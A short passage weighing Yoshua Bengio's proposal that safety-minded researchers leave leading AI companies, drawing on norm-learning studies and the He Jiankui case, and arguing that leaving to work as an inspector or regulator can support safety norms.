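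Yoshua Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies is the hardest proposal to judge. The laboratory game and the survey of young scientists suggested that newcomers learn a norm partly from colleagues who keep it. If the most careful researchers leave, new recruits will have fewer such colleagues to learn from. But staying helps only if people speak up, and most of those who knew about He Jiankui's plan kept quiet in public. The strongest case for leaving is that auditors and regulators need people who understand how these models are built. A researcher who leaves to inspect AI companies can do more for the norm than one who leaves the field, if the inspector has the power to stop a project.
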